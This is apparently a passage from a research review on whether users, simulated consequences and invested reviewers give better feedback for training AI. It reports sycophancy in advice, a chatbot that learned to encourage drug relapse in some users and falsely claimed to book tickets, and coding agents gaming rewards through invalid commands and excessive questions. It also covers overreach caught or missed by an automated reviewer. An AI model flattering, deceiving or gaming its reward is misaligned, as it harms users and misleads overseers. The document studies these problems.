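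Their main measure is the percentage of comparisons that the more agreeable response won, minus the percentage it lost. In the Chatbot Arena votes, for example, the more agreeable response won 28.4% of the time and lost 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two responses were equally agreeable.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF (the dataset Sharma and colleagues used) | Community Alignment |
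|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Users who entered their own prompts | Paid workers playing the part of users | Annotators in five countries |
| Gap for all claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap when the claim was low-stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| Gap when the claim was high-stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Across all claims, users favored agreement no more than the paid workers did. But when the user was in the wrong on a moral or personal matter, users clearly preferred the response that took their side, while the paid workers hardly did and the annotators slightly preferred the response that didn't. Users also favored agreement more when the claim was more consequential, whereas paid workers favored it less.

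We would expect this if people want support most when a lot depends on the answer. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts rate the answers. But the three groups rated different responses to different prompts, so their stakes may not explain the difference. Many people visit Chatbot Arena to try out chatbots and don't need the answers. The figures for high-stakes claims also include valid claims, where agreeing was right.

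The results also soften the earlier finding about hired raters. Sharma and colleagues found that workers rewarded responses that matched the user's views, but they didn't check whether the views were valid. In the same dataset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of about 15 points for valid factual claims, so some of what looked like a taste for flattery was probably a taste for correct answers. (The gap was just as large for contested moral claims, where it is harder to say what the right answer would have been.)

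### Advice about a quarrel

Users have most to gain from hearing that they are wrong when they ask for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every one of these posts. On average, the models' responses described the writer as not at fault in 51% of them.

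The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI's verdict on it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight rounds. Half of the people in each experiment got an AI that took their side.

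People who had discussed their own conflict with the supportive AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group did, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

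The people who only imagined a conflict also rated the supportive AI's responses 9% higher. So having a real relationship at stake didn't seem to make people stricter judges, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

The experiments may exaggerate how much people like flattery, because the alternative was harsh. In the second experiment, the researchers told the other AI to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many of these conflicts were ambiguous, so that verdict could be as wrong as the flattering one, and a balanced adviser might have earned better ratings than either. The researchers also measured what people said they would do about the conflict, not what they did. The version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026), has three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusions.

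### Honest but less popular

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a gentler alternative. They set up four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully, one to be mildly sycophantic, and another to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On survey questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. On factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. All four versions did about equally well on questions without such pressure, so the instructions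 had changed how the model responded to disagreement without changing its factual knowledge.

Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version about 0.8 points less respectful than the ordinary one, 0.6 points less satisfying and 0.5 points less trustworthy. A company that chose between the two by user ratings would pick the ordinary version, which gives in more easily.

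However, neither of the deliberately sycophantic versions got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. Users may like flattery only up to a point, in which case their ratings would make a model more flattering until it reached that point, but no further. The objective version's tone may also have lowered its ratings. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model did it, and they measured accuracy and approval in separate tests. If tone is the problem, a company could train a model to disagree more kindly without making it less accurate.

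In a second study, 198 people wrote emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so flattery may do little harm in easy everyday tasks.

### Singling out the people who reward it

Most users might still prefer the truth. A few people who reward flattery would hardly affect an opinion poll, but a chatbot can give different people different answers, so it can flatter those few without displeasing anyone else.

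Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another AI that played the users. In one scenario, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to using drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

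Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change. A company that ran only those tests, or looked at a random sample of conversations, could easily have missed the problem.

Two remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, but the harmful behavior persisted even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a second AI remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it had an unexpected effect when the chatbot had to book travel through a system that always failed. The chatbot learned to tell users that it had bought their tickets when it was trained without the filter, but with the filter it stopped lying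 and learned to talk them out of the trip.

The study shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave. Williams and colleagues think the danger is greater with users than with hired raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they go on to rate.

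Models adapt to what they are told about a user, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user's profile directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Sycophancy that didn't come from ratings

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have blamed ratings too much for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, testing the copies that developers had released from each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate good answers before they train it on preferences. After this imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

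Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, a later training stage that rewarded answers a computer can check raised agreement with users' opinions by nearly 12 points, more than preference training did in any comparison. So a company that stopped using ratings could still produce a sycophantic model.

AI judges can add to the problem too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge and varied how much the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values increased the model's unwarranted agreement by about 3 points. The judge had no stake in the answers, but its instructions led it to reward some of the same things that a flattered user would.

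These results are evidence against the idea that users' ratings are the main cause of sycophancy in every model. They are weaker evidence about what happened to GPT-4o, because the open models learned from fixed sets of better and worse answers, whereas OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave during their own conversations.

### What a thumbs-down is worth

Users know things that no hired rater can. In the Google experiments, people judged results for their own searches better than other assessors did, and only the person who asked for a birthday poem for their mother knows whether it suits her. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. Even while explaining its mistake, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

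That is probably right, and it is a good reason to collect thumbs-downs. But feedback that is mostly accurate can still train a model to flatter. Suppose that 80 of every 100 thumbs-downs mark real faults, such as code that doesn't run, and the other 20 punish advice that was accurate but unwelcome. The 80 might outweigh the 20 if the model had to behave the same way in every conversation, but it can distinguish a request for code from a question about a marriage. The same feedback can therefore train it to write better code and give more flattering advice.

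Thumbs-downs also can't reveal flattery that worked. Someone who believes they have received honest praise has no reason to complain about it.

A company could therefore rely most on users' ratings where a fault is easy to see, such as when a program crashes or a reply ignores half the question, and least where the user has asked the AI to judge their own conduct, beliefs or work.

### Rating before the answer proves right or wrong

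People who depend on advice have a strong reason to want it to be accurate, but they also want good news, which helps explain why they would reward flattery. A person waiting to hear whether a lump is dangerous needs the truth more than a rater with no stake does, and also has far more reason to want to hear that it's harmless. A larger stake can strengthen both wishes, and a rating given before the outcome is known can't show which one influenced it.

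But even someone who wanted only the truth would tend to reward agreement. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she was in the right in a quarrel with her sister, and believes that an AI judges such quarrels correctly 75% of the time. She should then consider the AI's answer 92% likely to be correct if it agrees with her, but only 43% likely if it disagrees. So she has good reason to rate the agreeing answer higher. If she was wrong and the AI agreed with her, her sincere rating will reward it for a mistake.

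Caring more about her sister wouldn't change either number. It would give her a reason to find out more, perhaps by asking someone else who was there. But she is being asked to rate the advice now, and her rating won't change the advice she has already received.

Ratings given after the outcome can avoid this problem when the outcome is clear. The simulated travelers in Williams and colleagues' experiment wanted a real ticket, and flattery would not have made up for the lack of one. They still rewarded the chatbot for saying that it had booked the trip, because they rated it in the chat, before they could find out whether they had a ticket.

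## Does feedback improve when evaluators see the consequences?

People who use an AI's output have a stake in it, but that stake can inform their rating only if they see the consequences before they rate. If they rate earlier, they are predicting how things will turn out, and much of what they know comes from the AI they are rating.

Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and asks a store's AI assistant which of three TVs has it. None of them does. One assistant falsely says that the cheapest TV is 8K, while another admits that none of them is. At the time of sale, the customer might rate the first assistant 5 out of 5 and the second 3. After a week with the wrong TV, the customer might rate the first 1 and the second 4.

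An assistant would learn to conceal missing features if trained on the early ratings and to admit them if trained on the later ones. The customer has the same money at stake in both ratings but knows more when giving the later one.

### Simulating the consequences

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some people get hurt in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators simulated consequences instead. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works like this in their shopping task:

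1. A large AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who needs a certain feature and talks to the chatbots of two online stores.
2. The simulated customer decides whether to buy one of the three items on offer or nothing.
3. The customer learns whether the item it bought has the feature.
4. The customer says which store gave better service, and the developer trains the assistant on these choices.

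What Liang and colleagues call ordinary RLHF skips the third step. The same large model gives the ratings in both versions, so the experiments compare early and late feedback from an AI, not from people.

The researchers trained small assistants for three jobs: helping shoppers, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. Each job had 10,000 training comparisons. The assistant could see the price and eight features of every option, but the customer had to ask about the features.

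Liang and colleagues also scored how much customers benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable TV costs $1,438 scores 0.77. The table gives the shopping results for one of the small models, with ratings converted to the same −1 to 1 scale.

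| When the simulated customer gave feedback in training | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning about the item it bought | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After getting full information | 0.31 | 0.24 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to leave the store, even though they gave the assistant almost perfect ratings. The hindsight scores are not much above zero, but in some scenarios no item was suitable, so leaving was the best possible result.

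A second training method produced the same pattern, with an average benefit of −0.51 after early feedback and 0.18 after hindsight feedback. The pattern also appeared in the restaurant and course tasks, where early feedback made customers more satisfied but left them worse off.

Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for false statements, an assistant trained with hindsight feedback on shopping alone averaged 50%, compared with 44% before training and 43% when trained on early feedback instead. Its score on a sycophancy test hardly changed.

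### Shoppers who found out

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two kinds of assistant. They told each person what to look for, such as a TV with 8K resolution. People could ask the assistant about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. After they rated the assistant, buyers learned whether the item had the feature. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

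| | Trained on early feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues reported a false-statement rate across the shopping scenarios of 80% for the assistant trained on early feedback and 0% for the other.

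People's first ratings of the assistant trained on hindsight feedback correlated with how much they benefited, but their first ratings of the other assistant didn't. First ratings may therefore become more informative once an assistant has stopped misleading people, although they would be a poor way to get it to stop.

These shoppers had no stake in how their purchase turned out, since they earned $1.10 for about five minutes whatever they bought and didn't receive a TV. Their ratings of the misleading assistant still fell by more than a point when they learned the truth. So the study is evidence that knowing the consequences improves feedback, but it didn't test whether bearing them does. A company might get much of the benefit of a disappointed customer's feedback by telling a disinterested rater what happened to the customer.

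The study also used only ten scenarios, despite having 200 participants. The assistants' answers were written in advance, so everyone given the same scenario and assistant chose from the same answers. The results are convincing for those ten scenarios but are weaker evidence about shopping in general.

### When the simulation is wrong

Hindsight feedback is only as good as the consequences that evaluators see. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation can make mistakes and still discourage deception, provided that none of its facts come from the assistant's claims. An assistant that lies about a TV can change what the customer believes and buys, but not whether the TV has 8K resolution in the simulation, so it gains nothing by lying.

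That argument covers deception but not every kind of error. If a simulation wrongly predicts that secondhand laptops never break, it will favor advice to buy them, and training will teach the assistant to give that advice without any deception. Collecting more feedback from the simulation won't correct this error, just as more ratings won't correct a mistake that all raters share.

The experiments hardly test this problem, because the consequences were easy to simulate correctly. A TV either has the feature or it doesn't, and Liang and colleagues write in the first version of the paper that evaluators received "ground truth information about the outcome". In one test, they replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the small model they were training. The average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from early feedback, so a somewhat less accurate simulation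 was good enough for shopping. Predicting whether someone will be glad they left their job is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simple query may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

The simulated customer also has to behave like a real one. To check this, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as the AI in all ten, and the AI's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but an AI that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

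Even accurate information about consequences can be incomplete. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback said the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who checked that dishwasher would find adjustable racks and be satisfied. To learn that the customer had overpaid by $180, the evaluator would also have to check the $770 model.

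Customers who buy nothing learn even less. In the study with people, these customers received no new information before their second rating, so they would not have known if the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

### Learning from what programmers do

Cursor trains its coding tool on real consequences, since it can observe what programmers do with the code the tool writes. SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build by December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

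The company first did this with Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, so the model had mainly learned not to show suggestions they would have rejected.

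In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, which can edit many files and run commands. In each five-hour cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from sessions with the current version, turns programmers' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests whether the new version has become worse and, if not, releases it. The speed matters because reactions to an old version are less reliable for improving the new one.

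Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two ways Cursor measures whether its AI did a good job. Cursor tracks how much of the AI's code is still in a project after fixed periods. It also has a language model read the programmer's next message. If the programmer moves on to another feature, the code probably worked, and if they paste in an error report, it probably didn't.

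Cursor ran an A/B test of its training on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. With the retrained model, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. If the first figure is a relative change and 80% of edits stayed before retraining, about 82% would stay afterwards.

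That would be a useful gain for a model with many users. But the first two measures are similar to the reactions that Cursor rewards. They are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved in ways programmers hadn't noticed.

### Two ways to escape a bad score

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. If a model earns 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failure, its average score for trying is negative on hard tasks, where its chance of success is below 50%. It can do better on those tasks by choosing anything that scores zero. Tab also had an option that scored zero, but Cursor wanted the model to use it.

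One of Composer's escapes was to issue an invalid command, because Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor fixed this by treating them as failures.

The other was harder to recognize as cheating. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask the programmer a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't simply penalize every question. But nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more, and it edited code less and less often. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring Composer and changed the reward.

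### Are real users harder to cheat?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step that turns a reaction into a score may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas programmers trying to get work done will notice if the model isn't helping. Each attempt to cheat therefore helps reveal a flaw in the training.

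Seeing the consequences plausibly improves feedback on failures that programmers run into, because a broken program won't run however persuasively a model presents it. Live use may also remove one opportunity for models to game the reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward.

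Cursor's examples don't support the claim very well, though. Cursor found the clarifying questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues mention no user complaints about them. A programmer who gets one sensible question can't tell that the model now asks everyone questions.

Cursor's staff also catch odd behavior without live users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main training takes place in simulated coding sessions. There, staff noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such habits. Having staff watch for problems may therefore matter more than having real users.

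Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Both exploits happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Even a reward that captured users' reactions perfectly would miss faults that please them, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. Cursor sells the model it describes, and it hasn't published a comparison of how often and for how long models cheat with real users and with simulated ones.

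### What arrives too late

Most Composer sessions are short, and the model gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But some of the problems caused by bad code take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with changes in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

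A study by He and colleagues found that programmers using Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month as they would have otherwise. That gain had disappeared after two months, but the code remained 41% more complex and drew 30% more warnings from software that scans for likely faults. These problems later slowed the projects down.

These projects show why "the programmer kept the edit" is an incomplete measure of quality. A programmer can be happy with each edit at the time and still end up with a program that is hard to change. The projects adopted Cursor before it began training Composer on live use, so they aren't evidence of what that training does.

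Liang and colleagues prove a result that shows how much waiting helps. It assumes that evaluators accurately judge everything that has happened so far, and that each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the step before. If they judge after N steps, the share of the possible difference between two answers that could still be to come is at most

**γ^(N+1)**

That share falls to 4% after 30 steps if γ is 0.9, but only to 73% if γ is 0.99. Hindsight feedback therefore becomes reliable quickly for choices whose effects come early, such as buying a TV. For choices that matter far into the future, evaluators may have to wait a very long time or trust a simulation of much less predictable events.

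### Which action deserves the credit?

Cursor expects its models to work alone for longer, with programmers returning every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the programmer will judge a finished piece of work. But that work may involve hundreds of actions, and a single verdict doesn't show which were good.

Composer 2's training applied the final reward to everything the model had written during a task, including its summaries of its own progress. If the task succeeded, a foolish step got the same reward as the step that solved the problem. When training a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor found that one invalid command among hundreds had little effect on the final reward, so it added a correction at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools were available. This helps when a person or program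 can recognize the mistake without waiting for the outcome.

Researchers are still working out how to estimate how much credit each action in a task deserves for the outcome. *RELACE* (2026) describes a method that helps by comparing, after the task ends, how likely the model is to choose each action with and without knowing the outcome. A model can learn much more from an outcome if training can connect it to the right decision, but the outcome has to be visible.

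### Rare harm and good luck

Some outcomes are too rare for a model to learn much from them. A coding shortcut might save programmers time whenever the AI uses it but expose private data once in 100,000 uses. In 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, so the feedback will usually come only from satisfied programmers. A leak may not be discovered for months, and it may harm the programmer's customers, whose reactions Cursor doesn't collect.

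Mediocre work can also turn out well by luck. Jackson and colleagues say that their reward signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to make progress. If programmers keep 80% of good edits and 75% of mediocre ones, for example, a developer would need about 1,100 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with many users can easily collect that many edits, and the luck then mostly averages out.

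Luck doesn't average out across evaluators when they all have the same luck. An AI that tells people to put all their savings into technology shares will seem wise to millions of users in a year when those shares rise. Each user has a large stake and has seen a real outcome, but all those outcomes depend on the same market. A careful adviser who recommended spreading the risk would get worse ratings that year, and training on those ratings would teach the AI to give reckless advice.

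### What science does with outcomes

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger looks to science for ways to supervise AI on questions that nobody can yet answer. Scientists have repeatedly come to agree on truths that no one knew before. Hubinger thinks an important reason is that they get outcome signals, such as whether an idea solves a practical problem or a theory correctly predicts the results of experiments. He compares this to rewarding an AI for outcomes.

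Unlike the owner of the $950 dishwasher, scientists can use a control group to see what would have happened without a treatment, which helps them separate its effect from luck. Cursor's A/B tests make the same kind of comparison between two versions of a model. They can't show which of a model's hundred actions helped, or reveal a harm that appears after the test ends.

Hubinger also points out limits. Many fields make progress without new experimental results, and philosophy sometimes does so without any experiments. Rewarding people for outcomes also encourages them to discover things but not to share them, and he notes that AI companies often keep what they learn to themselves. An AI trained only on results could become good at solving problems but not at explaining its solutions to a supervisor.

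Markets deal with delay by letting investors pay for a promising idea long before it succeeds or fails, because they expect to profit if it succeeds. Hubinger suggests an equivalent for AI, in which one model is trained to make accurate forecasts and another is rewarded for ideas that change those forecasts. Like simulated hindsight, this method would give the reward early, but both methods need someone to keep checking the forecasts against what happens. That is hardest for slow and rare harms, which the early reward was supposed to cover.

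## How carefully do people check AI work that they need?

People who need an AI's work check some of it closely and accept much of it with barely a look. They usually have more to lose than experiment participants who earned a few dollars for catching an AI's mistakes. But they also have a job to finish, and they have little reason to stop and check when the AI is nearly always right.

Researchers can't easily randomize who really needs an answer, so most of the evidence comes from records of people at work, or from experts doing a version of their normal job in which nothing depends on the result.

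### Recruiters with a better AI

If checking takes effort, people may stop once an AI makes few enough mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this problem mathematically and tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes. A random subset of the recruiters received an algorithm's recommendations. According to an account that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge applicants' math ability. The applicants' true scores came from an international test of adult skills and weren't obvious from the applications.

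Big Think reports that recruiters who got recommendations from a better AI did worse than those who used a weaker one. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each resume, followed the AI blindly and didn't improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

Better AI advice can lead to worse decisions if people stop checking it and let through more mistakes than the improved AI avoids. The recruiters were professionals, so experience with hiring doesn't seem to prevent this. But they weren't filling a job, and someone who had to work with the new employee might have kept reading the resumes.

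### Clicking "approve"

Users of coding agents have something to lose. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and a bad command can delete their work. For a long time, it asked for permission by default before most of these actions. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

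People can approve nearly every command and still check carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every command and catches every dangerous one will approve 99.9% of commands, while someone who reads none will approve 100%. But a high approval rate doesn't show that people are right to trust the AI, because the rate would be nearly the same if twice as many commands were dangerous.

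A more informative figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Users often reject a plan just to ask for something different, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch errors. Still, they must be reading at least some of the plans to reject that many. They may be saving their attention for the decisions that affect them most, since a plan determines whether they get the program they want, while a single command rarely matters much.

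To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and give them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, since only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

People refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second AI reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have stopped just under 90%.

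Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The later commands were no safer, so the drop looks like habit. Part of it could also be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who had been rushing from the start.

But these testers weren't going to use the AI's work, and nobody's project was at risk in the test environment. People protecting their own files might have caught more. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was explaining why it would make auto mode the default. It reports that business users who adopted the mode ship about 25% more code changes.

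Anthropic's evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users choose their own settings, and a programmer may approve actions by hand because the project is risky. The comparison also leaves out every session that the systems didn't flag.

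A project's owner knows what they meant, which an automated reviewer has to guess. Someone who asks an AI to "clean up" a set of changes knows whether that included permanently overwriting the project's history. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

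### Trust that comes with experience

People give an AI agent more control as they get used to it. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the figure was above 40% by users' 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

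Those interruptions are the best sign that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But part of the change would happen even if their attention stayed the same, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent probably give up long before their 750th session.

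Automatic approval may have risen without users becoming less careful. Anthropic notes, in a text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, that the tool started out asking about every action, so some users may just have been adjusting it to suit preferences they already had.

Experience can justify some trust, but less than it seems to. Suppose someone has approved 1,000 commands without any harm. The true rate of harmful commands could still be about 3 in 1,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. If a harmful command would destroy 20 hours of work, the average loss could be as high as 3.6 minutes per command. A ten-second look would then be worth taking even if it caught only one harmful command in 20. If the worst likely harm were half an hour of lost work, the average loss would be at most about five seconds, which is less time than the look takes, and the person could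 reasonably stop looking.

People whose trust in an AI is justified, rather than habitual, still check its work more closely when there is more reason to. There is some evidence that scientists do this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. These follow-ups are an imperfect measure of checking, because a scientist may correct an error without telling ChatGPT, or may ask for a revision only to get shorter sentences.

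### Code that passed its tests

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and each project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. These maintainers may be the clearest example of supervisors who have a stake in the work because they use it. A contributor can submit a change and never come back, but the maintainers will have to fix it when it breaks, explain it to users and build on it for years. They also know the project well enough to see problems that a stranger would miss.

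METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three well-known projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AIs real bugs from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. Most of the changes had passed those tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them who or what had written any of the changes.

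The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR used that figure as its baseline. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have refused roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of fixing bugs that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests alone, but only bugs that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough.

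Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change:

- It didn't solve the problem, or it had bugs of its own.
- It solved the problem but broke other code in the project.
- It worked, but the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are errors that the automated tests missed. The third is mainly a problem for whoever maintains the code, and a rater who never sees the code again has little reason to mind. It is still a real problem, since He et al. found that projects that adopted Cursor ended up with more complex code, which later slowed them down.

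The newest model METR tested was from 2025, and today's models may do much better. The AIs also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after the maintainers object. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

A bigger limitation of the study as evidence about stakes is that the maintainers knew none of these changes would go into their projects. They had the knowledge and habits of people with a stake, but not the stake itself. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they had a reason to be thorough. They also lost nothing by refusing a change, whereas in real life refusing a fix can leave users with the bug until someone writes a better one. That might help explain why they turned down almost a third of the human-written changes, though standards can also shift over the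 years and maintainers can disagree.

The study also has no comparison group of reviewers without a stake. The ideal group would be programmers who know the project just as well but will never maintain it. If they accepted far more of the same changes, that would be good evidence that expecting to maintain the code makes reviewers stricter. METR's own staff reviewed AI-written code in an earlier study, but those changes came from only one model and were much larger, averaging over 500 lines of code compared with 17 in this study. The difference between the test results and the maintainers' decisions therefore shows that expert review catches things that tests miss, but not how much of the maintainers' strictness comes from their stake.

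A stricter reviewer isn't always better, either. To learn whether the maintainers were right, someone would have to use both the code they accepted and the code they rejected, then count the problems each caused.

### Developers who misjudged their speed

Using an AI's work every day doesn't necessarily teach people how much it helps them. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes an experiment METR ran in the first half of 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet they believed it had sped them up.

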